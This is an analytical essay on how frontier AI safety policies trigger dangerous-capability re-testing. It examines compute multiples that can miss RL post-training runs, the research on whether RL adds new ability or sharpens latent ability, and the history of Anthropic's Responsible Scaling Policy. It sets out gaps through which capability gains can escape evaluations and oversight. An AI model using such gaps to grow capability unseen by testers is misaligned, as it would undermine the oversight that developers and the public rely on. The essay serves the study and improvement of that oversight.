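| 5% | 50% | 1.43 | Does not fire | Does not fire | 4.00 |
| 20% | 200% | 2.50 | Fires | Does not fire | 7.00 |

Solving for r gives 12.5% when the ratio is 2 and 50% when it is 4. A tenfold increase in RL compute therefore sets off a twofold trigger only if RL already used at least an eighth as much compute as pretraining, and a fourfold trigger only if it used at least half as much.

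Epoch AI earlier estimated that o1's reasoning training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. That would put the ratio below 1.82, too low for o3 to trigger even OpenAI's original twofold rule. OpenAI did test o3 for dangerous capabilities, and its system card places the model below the "High" level in all three areas the company tracked, but a rule based on raw compute would probably not have required those tests.

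Some evidence supports the assumption of equal pretraining. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, says that OpenAI used the GPT-4o base model for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and that post-training alone drove 18 months of improvement. If so, a trigger that counted only pretraining would have shown a ratio of exactly 1 for the whole period. The denominator is also uncertain, since Epoch AI puts GPT-4o's training compute at between 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An outsider who learned the exact size of o1's RL run could therefore still be wrong about r by a factor of five.

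### The forecast that RL would catch up

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that spending on the RL stage was still small at every company. In the passage Epoch AI quotes, he says that raising it from $100,000 to $1 million was enough for "huge gains", and that companies were working to raise it to hundreds of millions and then billions. It isn't clear whether he had particular models in mind. DeepSeek later disclosed that it spent $202,000 on R1-Zero, which falls within his range.

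Those sums were small compared with the cost of pretraining. Epoch AI cites Amodei as saying that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. For a $30 million model, raising the RL budget from $0.1 million to $1 million adds about 3% to the cost. An RL budget of hundreds of millions would exceed that model's entire training cost.

In May 2025 Epoch AI estimated when this growth would have to slow. The largest training runs then used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The best public estimate of RL compute for a leading reasoning model was Epoch's own figure for R1, 6 × 10²³ FLOP, which was a little over two orders of magnitude lower. If RL compute grew tenfold every three to five months, it would close that gap in roughly seven to eleven months. Its growth would then have to slow to that of total training compute, about fourfold a year, because a developer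 cannot use more compute for RL than it has. Josh You, who wrote the analysis, noted that progress could also be held back by a shortage of suitable problems, weak transfer beyond mathematics and code, and the large amount of compute needed for experiments that outsiders could not see.

If we start instead from the corrected range for R1, 6 × 10²¹ to 6 × 10²² FLOP, RL compute growing at the same rate would take about 10 to 21 months to reach the frontier, arriving between early 2026 and early 2027. This later date holds only if R1 is a fair stand-in for the leading models. OpenAI had far more compute than DeepSeek and may have used much more of it on o1 and o3. In June 2025, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and Kourabi, 2025) still described the laboratories' spending on RL as generally small relative to pretraining.

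### Grok 4 and the meaning of "pretraining scale"

A month later xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, announced in *Grok 4* (2025) that it had run RL "at pretraining scale" on Colossus, its cluster of 200,000 GPUs, with more than ten times the compute used before. In *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, Stephanie Palazzolo of The Information, a technology news site, reported that xAI used ten times as much compute on RL for Grok 4 as for Grok 3.

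Taken at face value, this still might not set off a twofold trigger. Suppose Grok 4 had the same pretraining as Grok 3, used as much compute for RL as for pretraining, and used ten times as much RL compute as Grok 3. Grok 3's total would then be 1.1 times the pretraining compute and Grok 4's would be 2 times, a ratio of 1.82. If RL matched pretraining only in GPU time, the ratio would probably be lower, because chips do fewer operations per hour in RL. Epoch AI assumes they reach 5–20% of peak speed in RL and 15–35% in pretraining. At the midpoints of those ranges, RL does half as many operations as pretraining in the same GPU time, and the ratio falls to 1.43.

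Musk's remarks at the launch suggest a much larger ratio. According to R&D World, he said that training had grown by an order of magnitude from Grok 2 to Grok 3 and by another from Grok 3 to Grok 4. If he meant all training, the second ratio is 10, and every trigger discussed so far would fire. Estimates from this one launch therefore range from 1.4 to 10, and xAI gave no FLOP figure that would settle the question. Jimmy Ba, an xAI co-founder, also claimed that the company used ten times more RL compute than any rival, but this is hard to credit because the rivals had not said how much they used.

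xAI reports a sixfold improvement in the compute efficiency of its training as well. If that came on top of the tenfold increase, the RL run was worth around 60 times the previous one in effective terms. A raw count would leave the sixfold part out.

### GPT-5: a stronger model with less compute

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, raises a different problem because it probably used less total training compute than GPT-4.5, the company's large general model from earlier that year. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) calls this very likely. Post-training budgets were still small, so OpenAI could gain more from an extra dollar spent on post-training than on pre-training, and it applied the new methods to a smaller model.

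Epoch AI illustrates the saving with round numbers. GPT-4.5 gets $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training, while a model of equal performance made with the newer methods gets $20 million and $2 million. These aren't estimates of what OpenAI paid. If they were close, and if cost tracked compute, the ratio of the new model's compute to the old one's would be 22/202, or about 0.11. Under a rule that compares each model with the last one tested, the more capable successor would then count as a much smaller model. Counting RL compute in full doesn't help, because the drop in pretraining is much larger than the amount RL adds.

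According to Epoch AI, OpenAI didn't apply the same post-training to GPT-4.5 because experiments on a larger model take longer and cost more, suitable training problems were scarce, and Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding. OpenAI's total spending on research compute still rose, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Much of that money goes to trial runs, which are left out when only the final training run is counted.

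GPT-5 was an extreme case of a broader pattern. Epoch AI notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models, including o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. If OpenAI had set a trigger in March 2023 at four times GPT-4's raw compute, o3 would therefore not have reached it.

Epoch AI expected this to be temporary. Once post-training makes up a large part of the budget, tripling it nearly triples the total, and the analysts thought GPT-6 would probably need more compute than GPT-4.5. They also noted that distillation makes training compute harder to count, because a larger model writes the smaller one's training data.

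### Disclosures from smaller developers and open models

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, provides the clearest evidence that RL compute can exceed pretraining compute. Its *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) says the company scaled RL 20-fold on the same pretrained model it had used for Composer 1, and that post-training used more compute than pretraining that model had.

This case is unusually useful because the base model did not change. If nearly all the post-training was RL, and Composer 1 used a twentieth as much, then RL compute equal to pretraining would give the new model 1.90 times Composer 1's total training compute (2/1.05). The ratio reaches 2 when the new model's RL is about 111% of pretraining, and 4 only at 375%. Cursor's statement puts RL above 100%, so a twofold trigger might or might not be met, even though RL increased 20-fold and the company says this made the model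 significantly stronger.

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* says that 85% of the model's compute went into "additional training and RL" on top of Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. If the other 15% is Moonshot's original training, total compute is 6.7 times that of the starting model, enough to pass triggers set at 2, 4 and 6 times. But the 85% includes continued pretraining on code, so RL's share is smaller. Composer 2 started from the same Kimi checkpoint and scored 52.2% on Cursor's own benchmark of coding tasks, while Composer 2.5 scored 63.2%. Cursor does not give the compute for each version separately, which makes the comparison less clear.

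Cursor also runs RL on real user interactions and releases an improved checkpoint several times a day. No single update like this could come close to doubling compute, so the trigger works only if the developer keeps a running total of compute and compares it with the total for the last fully tested version. Continuing RL after release is spreading beyond coding tools. Patel and Kourabi point out that a developer can release a model, continue the RL and update it, as DeepSeek did with R1.

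Open-weight developers have published more, though often in units that do not give a share of pretraining:

- **DeepSeek-V3.** The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* lists 5,000 GPU-hours of post-training in a total of 2.788 million, or about 0.2%.
- **DeepSeek-R1.** The 147,000 GPU-hours behind DeepSeek's $294,000 bill are 29 times V3's own post-training and about 5% of V3's total. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on post-training, counts them all as RL, although some went on supervised data.
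- **Olmo 3.1 Think 32B.** The same book reports that the RL stage of this November 2025 model from the Allen Institute for AI ran for four weeks on 200 GPUs. That is about 134,000 GPU-hours, close to DeepSeek's total, for a model with fewer active parameters. Individual experiments on RL methods could by 2026 take 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours each.
- **MiMo-V2.6.** Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on RL for the Pro version of this 2026 model and $0.9 million for the smaller Flash version, according to *MiMo-V2.6* (2026). Over the course of RL, scores on DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, rose from 58.4 to 72.6 for Pro and from 48.7 to 65.7 for Flash.

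The Pro figure is about nine times what DeepSeek paid for all of R1's post-training and about half the cost of pretraining V3. That suggests RL's cost is no longer negligible for a model of this class, but calculating its share of the training cost would require MiMo's own pretraining cost.

*MiMo-V2.6* also breaks down the cost of RL. Generating attempts took 43.8%, updating the model took 43.5%, and the remaining 12.7% went to a grader, which judges the quality of an attempt beyond whether it passes the tests. A rule to "count the RL" would therefore need to specify which parts to include. Counting only the updates would leave out more than half the cost of the run, while counting everything would include the grader's work, which doesn't involve the trained model's parameters. The grader's share may grow as RL moves to tasks without a simple right answer.

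### Where RL is still small

The description of RL post-training as "small in FLOP" fits the first generation of reasoning models well. It is true of R1 based on DeepSeek's reported settings, of Llama-Nemotron Ultra and Phi-4-reasoning based on Epoch AI's estimates, and probably of o1. It can also be true of newer models that learn mainly from a stronger model's outputs, because the compute-intensive RL was done on the stronger model.

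It is false for Composer 1.5, and false for Grok 4 if xAI's phrase refers to operations. For models like these, leaving RL out of the count would miss about half the training compute or more. Including it makes a raw count much more sensitive to further RL growth, because once RL compute equals pretraining compute, a tenfold increase in RL raises the total 5.5-fold. If growth then slows to the fourfold a year that Epoch AI expects, a trigger set at a twofold increase would fire about every six months, and one set at a fourfold increase about once a year. This assumes developers don't switch to smaller base models, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.

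RL's share of compute is unknown for o3 and GPT-5, but after a tenfold rise from o1 it is risky to assume that the share is negligible. There is no public estimate for the leading closed models of 2026, including GPT-6, and an outsider could not easily make one. Epoch AI inferred Claude 3.5 Sonnet's total compute from its benchmark scores, so the estimate can't serve as an independent check on capability. For Claude Opus 4, a larger Anthropic model from 2025, Epoch AI gives a range of 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which it labels "speculative". The top of that range is four times the bottom, the same ratio as the increase that Anthropic's trigger was meant to detect.

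## Does RL add ability or bring out what the base model has?

A re-testing rule that misses an RL run does little harm if the earlier safety test already showed what the model would be able to do after the run. Suppose a base model can write a working exploit for some software flaw once in 1,000 attempts, and RL raises its success rate to nine in ten. A tester who had sampled the base model a few thousand times would probably have seen the exploit and could have warned about it. But if the base model had no realistic chance of writing the exploit until RL taught it how, the tester could have discovered the ability only by running the RL or something close to it.

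Newly learned ability therefore uses up the safety buffer, unlike gains the testers have already seen. Researchers have disagreed since 2025 about how much new ability RL produces, and the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls the debate unresolved.

### Measuring rare successes with pass@k

Most of the evidence uses pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. At large k, pass@k also counts problems that a model solves only rarely, so researchers use it to estimate latent ability.

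To calculate it for one problem, they sample n answers, count the c correct ones and work out

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. The fraction is the chance that all k chosen answers are wrong. In the earlier example, two of eight attempts at 17 × 24 were correct, so pass@1 is 25%. Eight attempts make 28 possible pairs, of which 15 contain two wrong answers, so pass@2 is 1 − 15/28, or 46%.

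If each attempt succeeds with a known probability p, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − p)^k. In a hypothetical test with two problems, the base model solves problem A 20% of the time and problem B 1%. After RL, the model solves A 90% of the time but B only 0.01%.

| Attempts (k) | Base: A | Base: B | Base: average | After RL: A | After RL: B | After RL: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1% | 10.5% | 90% | 0.01% | 45.0% |
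| 10 | 89.3% | 9.6% | 49.4% | 100% | 0.1% | 50.0% |
| 100 | 100% | 63.4% | 81.7% | 100% | 1.0% | 50.5% |
| 256 | 100% | 92.4% | 96.2% | 100% | 2.5% | 51.3% |

RL has made the model four times as accurate on a single attempt, but the base model matches it when each gets about ten attempts and does much better at 256. A majority vote, like the one DeepSeek took over 64 GPT-4o answers, would not show this, because it discards a correct answer that appears only once.

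### The finding that base models overtake

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran this comparison on real models, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. For mathematics, they tested Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B, each before and after RL, on six test sets ranging from school word problems to AIME 2024. They also tested two coding models and one that reads diagrams.

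The RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem. As the number of attempts, k, rose into the tens or hundreds, the models without RL caught up and then passed them. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at k = 128. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its RL-trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

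Yue and colleagues then trained the 7-billion-parameter model themselves on 2,000 competition problems from a set called Omni-MATH. They tested it on 821 held-out problems from the same set and on MATH500, which is easier:

| RL steps | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH500 pass@1 | MATH500 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
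| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Most of the gain in accuracy came in the first 150 steps, while pass@256 hardly changed. The next 300 steps raised accuracy on Omni-MATH by about three points but lowered pass@256 by more than four. The drop in pass@256 also depends on the algorithm. Of the six that Yue and colleagues compared, three matched or slightly beat the base model at k = 256 on the held-out problems. Their claim that RL adds no new ability therefore has better support than their claim that it usually removes some.

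A model given hundreds of attempts will sometimes guess the right answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have a 64% chance of solving a given problem at least once in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues removed the AIME problems that the model could occasionally answer without working, which left 18, and the curves still crossed. They also read the working behind correct answers to the hardest problems. They could judge six of these AIME problems for the base model, and five had at least one valid solution. For the RL-trained model, it was four of six. These samples are tiny, but the coding curves had the same shape, and a program that passes a full set of tests is very unlikely to be a guess.

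Distillation gave a different result. A Qwen model fine-tuned on R1's reasoning beat its base model at every k tested. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers can thus add ability that sampling the base model would not have revealed. Several of the cheapest reasoning models described earlier relied on distillation.

### Longer runs and better-chosen problems

Yue and colleagues' longest run produced about 460,000 answers, compared with 5.3 million for R1-Zero, so it may have been too short for the model to discover anything new. Nvidia researchers led by Mingjie Liu made this case in *ProRL* (May 2025). They argued that prolonged RL extends what a model can solve, but narrows it in fields the base model had already learned well. They started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. To keep it exploring, they penalized it for drifting from a reference copy and regularly reset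 that copy. The second version of their model was trained with RL for 3,000 steps.

In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test of the released ProRL models, with between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts per question depending on the task. Four of the eight authors had also worked on ProRL. Of 3,404 questions, the second ProRL model and its starting model both solved 2,388 and neither solved 793. The ProRL model alone solved 48, while the starting model alone solved 175, more than three times as many. The gains were mostly outside mathematics, as ProRL's argument would predict, and the first ProRL model kept a lead on three kinds of puzzle at every number of attempts tested.

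Much of what looks like new ability when models get one attempt disappears when they get many. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, the first ProRL model was right 96% of the time with one attempt and its starting model 12%, but with 2,048 attempts both solved every question. On a puzzle about counting legs, RL raised single-attempt accuracy from 4% to 28%, but with 1,024 attempts the starting model reached 40% and the ProRL model 30%.

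Even the 48 new successes don't prove that the starting model could not have solved those questions. A model that fails 1,024 times in a row could still have a true success rate as high as about 0.3% (at 95% confidence). Wu and colleagues also point out that a language model normally gives some tiny probability to every possible text, including correct solutions. "Unable" therefore has to mean "unable within a stated number of attempts", and for a safety tester the relevant number is how many attempts an attacker could make.

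The number of attempts per problem during training also affects the results of RL. The ProRL models made 16 attempts at each problem, and their scores levelled off after about 3,000 steps. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) continued training from that point with 512 attempts per problem, and the scores began to rise again. Some apparent limits of RL are therefore due to the training settings. But a higher average score could mean either that the model solved new problems or that it more often solved ones it could already solve.

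*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for both the gains and the losses. RLVR, or RL with verifiable rewards, trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check. If the model gets one of eight attempts at a problem right, its success rate is probably high enough that 256 attempts would almost certainly include a correct one. More training on that problem can hardly improve pass@256, but it concentrates the model on a few favoured solutions, so the model stops solving problems that depend on rarer ones.

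When Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model, it solved some problems that it had previously failed 256 times, but it no longer solved a larger number that it had solved before. A few of the new successes would appear by chance in any fresh batch of attempts. Stronger evidence comes from runs that trained only on problems with no correct attempt, which raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult tests. To get a training signal from these problems, they scored each wrong attempt at −1 without subtracting the group average, so the training pushed the model away from its failures. At k = 256, their final method matched or slightly exceeded the base model on three test sets and beat it by ten points on AIME 2025, a difference of only three problems out of 30.

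Larger gains have come from combining RL with a teacher's solutions. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that alternates RL with fine-tuning on about 20 of these solutions per round, chosen for problems at the edge of what the model can do. Across five models, the method raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points, while plain RL lowered it by 0.5. Training on the teacher's solutions is a small amount of distillation, so we can't tell from this result what RL can add alone. It does mean that a developer can extend a model's ability with very little extra data.

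### Experiments that control the pretraining

Outsiders don't know what was in a commercial model's pretraining data, so a skill that seems "new" may just have been rare in that data. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by making all the data themselves. They pretrained 100-million-parameter models on artificial arithmetic stories that needed 2 to 10 operations, then applied RL to stories of different lengths. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was right, which rules out lucky guesses.

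RL raised pass@1 on stories of 2 to 10 operations but left pass@128 unchanged, as Yue and colleagues would expect. RL on stories of 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could occasionally solve, raised pass@128 on those stories and on stories of 15 to 20 operations, where the base model almost always failed. The best gain was 42%. RL on much longer stories or on familiar ones worked less well. Zhang and colleagues concluded that RL adds ability at the "edge of competence" and mainly sharpens existing ability elsewhere. They also found that RL could extend a skill to stories with unfamiliar subject matter if that type of story made up 1% of the pretraining data, but not if it made up 0.1% or less.

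This does much to reconcile the two sides, since popular maths tests cover material that base models know well. However, the experiment's models were more than 300 times smaller than the largest in Yue and colleagues' tests, and adding operations is an unusually clean way to make problems harder. In *OMEGA* (2025), a benchmark for larger models, RL strengthened separate mathematical skills, but accuracy stayed near zero in most settings that required a new strategy, a harder kind of novelty.

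*EvoLM* (Qi, Nie and colleagues, 2025) varied the training stages in more realistic conditions. The team trained over 100 models of 1 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, changing the amount of general pretraining, further pretraining on mathematics, supervised fine-tuning and RL. For a 4-billion-parameter model, RL raised single-attempt accuracy in mathematics from 22.0% to 27.8% and pass@16 from 47.6% to 58.4%. The rise in pass@16 is not enough to establish new ability, because 16 attempts are too few to show what the model could do before RL. When Qi and colleagues prolonged the RL on a smaller model, pass@16 fell sharply after four passes through the data while the share of correct answers on solvable problems kept rising, which they interpreted as sharpening.

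In EvoLM, RL's benefit also tended to grow with the amount of extra mathematical pretraining, and without any, RL could leave a model worse than fine-tuning alone had. The same RL run can therefore add almost nothing to one base model and a lot to another, which is another reason its FLOP count is a poor guide to the gain.

### Tasks with several steps and tools

An agent that searches, reads the result and searches again can reach answers that a model cannot get by retrying a single step. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested whether RL adds ability in this setting. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with RL on 200 search questions, then gave the trained and original models 64 attempts each per question, with up to five searches per attempt.

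| Task (100 questions each) | Solved by original | Solved after RL | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no tools | 84 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Two searches, the second depending on the first | 77 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

On the dependent searches, the base and RL-trained models were almost level at one attempt, and the RL-trained model pulled ahead as k grew, the reverse of what Yue and colleagues found. But this rests on only five gains and one loss. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time. Pooling the two search tasks gives ten gains and two losses, for which the figure is about 4%. The contrast with supervised fine-tuning on the same 200 questions is firmer. On dependent searches, the RL-trained model solved nine questions that the fine-tuned model missed, while the reverse happened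 only once. Zhai and colleagues attribute the expansion to RL shifting the model towards strategies it already had, chiefly in how it uses what it finds, which is very close to sharpening.

Sharpening can produce new ability on long tasks because the chance of finishing a chain of steps is the product of the chances for each step, which *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) calls the "multiplicative barrier". If a task has 50 steps and a model gets each right 80% of the time, with no chance to recover from an error, it finishes about once in 70,000 attempts. If RL raises each step to 95%, the model finishes about once in 13. Pass@k on single steps would show no new ability, while pass@1,000 on the whole task would go from about 1% to nearly 100%. For the long tasks that worry safety testers most, such as breaking into a network, there is therefore little difference between bringing out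 ability and adding it.

None of these experiments used a model with more than 32 billion parameters, and none used nearly as much compute for RL as for pretraining. Cursor says it did RL on that scale for Composer 1.5. The experiments were also limited to mathematics, code, puzzles and search, where a program can check the answers. The evidence that RL mostly sharpens existing abilities is good for small models on familiar maths problems, but the evidence either way is weak for the largest agentic models of 2026.

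### Latent ability, reliable ability and risk

Even if RL only made a model's existing abilities more reliable, it would still change how dangerous the model is. A model that succeeds at a task once in 1,000 attempts on average will almost certainly fail on a single attempt, and has a 37% chance of failing 1,000 times in a row. If RL raises its success rate to nine in ten, it has a 99% chance of succeeding within two attempts.

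How much this matters depends on whether the attacker can recognise a success. Someone attacking software can run each exploit against a private copy of the program and see whether it works. If an attempt takes 10,000 tokens and a million tokens cost $10, then 1,000 attempts cost $100. At that price, a success rate of 0.1% is already a threat, and RL mostly saves the attacker time. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) notes that in legitimate use, too, repeated attempts and automatic checks are most valuable on problems a model rarely solves. RL can remove some of those rare solutions, so a developer that publishes both models should not assume that tests of the RL-trained version also cover the base model.

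One correct set of instructions among 999 flawed ones is of little use to a novice trying to grow a dangerous pathogen, who can't tell them apart and would need weeks in a laboratory to try each. Nearly all the danger therefore comes from how reliably the model gives correct instructions. A tester who found the same "capacity" before and after RL would be seriously mistaken to conclude that the old assessment still applied.

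Sampling the base model many times on each task is still a useful early warning. Zhang and colleagues advise developers to train on tasks that a model fails at one attempt but solves within k attempts, because RL improves those most. A safety tester can use the same filter to list the dangerous tasks that the model is likely to do reliably after the next RL run. The list will be too long, because RL won't make the model reliable at every task on it. In Yue and colleagues' experiment, the base model's pass@256 was 69% on the held-out problems, but 450 steps of RL brought single-attempt accuracy to only 28%. The list will also be limited to tasks that a program can mark, since no expert will read hundreds of answers to every question.

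A short RL run on the dangerous tasks would give a closer estimate. In that experiment, the first 150 steps produced about 80% of the accuracy gained by step 450. A short run would still miss the effect of new training methods and anything the model might later learn from a stronger teacher.

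## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: from a compute multiple and a calendar to judgement

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, has gone through nine versions since September 2023. Anthropic has substantially changed the re-testing rule twice. In October 2024 it doubled the calendar interval, and in February 2026 it replaced the compute multiple with its own judgement of how capable a model is.

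| Versions | In force | Change in the model | Calendar rule | What Anthropic must then do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 to October 2024 | 4 times the effective compute of the last tested model | Every 3 months | Test for dangerous capabilities |
| 2.0 to 2.2 | October 2024 to February 2026 | 4 times the effective compute, judged by automated tests | 6 months' worth of fine-tuning and elicitation | Carry out a comprehensive assessment |
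| 3.0 to 3.4 (wording of 3.4) | From February 2026 | A public model is "significantly more capable", or an internal one poses significantly greater risks | Every 3 to 6 months | Publish a risk analysis |

### Three months, missed by three days

In practice, the first rule meant testing any frontier model that had reached four times the compute of the last one tested, even partway through a training run. Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) adds that staff re-tested the company's most capable model every three months to account for improvements in fine-tuning. Google DeepMind chose the same interval. The next quarterly round would therefore have covered a large RL stage even if that stage added little to the compute count.

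How much a test covers also depends on how hard the testers try to elicit the model's capabilities. Anthropic noted that RL in a particular domain, better prompts and supervised fine-tuning can all help a model complete a task, so testers can't guarantee they have found everything the model can do. It saw no clear line between trying extremely hard to elicit a dangerous capability and training the model to have it. The same difficulty arose in the experiments on RL and latent ability.

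Anthropic reviewed the policy's first year in October 2024 and found four ways in which it had not followed the policy's exact terms. Anthropic (2026) reports in its log of policy changes that it had finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month limit. It had also replaced some placeholder tests of autonomy without updating the policy, although one reading of the policy required an update.

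The other two shortfalls were more serious for a rule meant to catch post-training gains. Some evaluations lacked basic elicitation, such as best-of-N (sampling several answers and keeping the best) or chain-of-thought prompting (asking the model to write out its working). A test without chain-of-thought prompting can badly understate what a model can already do, and even more so what it could do after RL. In one domain, staff had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold safety buffer that version 1.0 called for. Anthropic said it had no technique for predicting a buffer with confidence and had relied on observation and rough estimates. It judged that all four shortfalls posed minimal risk.

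### Why the interval doubled

Anthropic said it moved to six months because the three-month schedule had pushed teams to test often when they could have been testing more thoroughly and improving their methods. It also said that the three extra days had let staff refine their elicitation and produce better evaluations, and that a longer interval would avoid rushed work.

The buffer arithmetic from the first section gives a rough idea of the effect of the longer interval. With a fourfold compute interval, a sixfold buffer leaves room for post-training gains not yet seen by testers that are worth at most a 1.5-fold increase in compute. In a footnote to version 2.2, Anthropic informally estimated that post-training improvements were worth about a threefold increase each year. At that rate, gains reach 3^(1/4), or 1.32-fold, after the old interval of three months and 3^(1/2), or 1.73-fold, after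 the new interval of six. They pass the 1.5-fold limit after about four and a half months, so the old buffer would have covered the old interval but not the new one.

Anthropic removed the sixfold requirement in the same revision, so it did not break its own rule. It said the science of evaluations was not mature enough to specify precisely how large a buffer should be, and it asked staff for informal forecasts instead. The explanation was candid, but the change meant outsiders could no longer check whether the interval was short enough for the buffer.

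Better testing may have justified the longer wait. Anthropic's estimate implies a further 1.32-fold gain over the additional three months. If testers used that time to find abilities that amounted to a larger gain, the model would have had less room to improve undetected than under the quicker schedule. This is plausible because the earlier tests had omitted something as simple as asking a model to show its working. But the threefold figure comes from an estimate of progress between 2018 and May 2024, before the first reasoning models. Anthropic published version 2.0 about a month after OpenAI previewed o1, when the rate of improvement from post-training was about to become much harder to estimate from past progress.

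### What version 2.2 counted

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) introduced the test of whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through a comprehensive assessment. Version 2.2 kept the wording. Staff were to make a quick preliminary assessment of new models, and of existing ones as needed. Either a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and elicitation required a comprehensive assessment.

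Anthropic defined effective compute by performance on relevant tasks but planned to track it during pretraining, so the compute condition could miss gains from RL. In the first section's hypothetical example, tests during pretraining would have missed the 16-fold gain that the same tests would have found in the finished model. Anthropic called the tracking method an open research question and said it might replace effective compute with another metric.

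The calendar condition was a substitute for a metric that Anthropic did not have. It covered a broad range of improvements, including better prompting and better agent scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. A large RL run could count towards the condition only as "finetuning", so a month in which Anthropic trained its first reasoning model would have counted the same as a month in which it improved some prompts.

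The wording also did not specify whether the six months ran from the start of the last assessment, its end or the model's release. Once a model met either condition, Anthropic aimed to finish the assessment and decide what to do within about a month, so the gap between completed assessments could reach seven months.

When neither condition was met, Anthropic left any further testing to its Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy. Where the policy was unintentionally ambiguous, the company would follow the officer's or chief executive's judgement and try to clarify the text in the next update. The officer could have ordered tests after every significant RL run, but the policy did not require it, and outsiders could not know which runs the officer had considered.

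The comprehensive assessment made some allowance for later improvement. Staff had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a capability threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". Anthropic had in mind people who might fine-tune the model through its products or steal it. By "widely accessible" it meant methods that a moderately resourced group could use without large amounts of custom infrastructure or confidential information. Anthropic's own next RL run could easily need both. Only the informal forecasts, in which staff estimated how the model would perform on the same tests at the next round, could account for such a run.

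The rule for pausing training had a similar gap. While a model needed stronger security than Anthropic had in place, the company would not train another model of comparable or greater capability. To enforce this, it would monitor the new model during pretraining and pause if its effective compute reached the first model's. A new model could stay below that level throughout pretraining and pass it during RL.

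### How much capability can grow in six months

A calendar rule fixes the time between tests, but the amount of progress in that time can vary. If a measure of capability doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(T/d) over T months.

METR's task horizon is one such measure. It is the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time at 89 days since 2024, compared with about seven months from 2019 to 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gave roughly four months.

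| Doubling time of task horizons | Growth in 3 months | Growth in 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.3-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 4 months | 1.7-fold | 2.8-fold |
| 89 days | 2.0-fold | 4.1-fold |

These factors matter most when a warning level covers a narrow range. In version 2.2, Anthropic used an early checkpoint for dangerous autonomy: the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. Suppose a model's horizon was two hours when Anthropic tested it. If horizons doubled every four months, it would reach about 5.7 hours six months later. If they doubled every 89 days, it would reach 8.3 hours and cross the whole fourfold range between two tests.

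The comparison is loose, because METR's horizon is based on a 50% success rate on its own tasks and Anthropic did not define its checkpoint that way. A fourfold rise in task length also does not mean a fourfold rise in danger, since a model that can write software for eight hours is not necessarily any better at helping a novice grow a pathogen. The trend also includes gains from new base models, some of which would have triggered the compute condition before the six months were up. The table therefore probably overstates what the calendar condition alone would have let through.

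However, an average trend hides sudden jumps, such as the one from V3 to R1 in less than two months. OpenAI released the full version of o1 in December 2024 and o3 about four months later, in April 2025. If OpenAI had followed Anthropic's calendar and last tested at o1's release, a three-month limit would have run out before o3 came out, but a six-month limit would not have.

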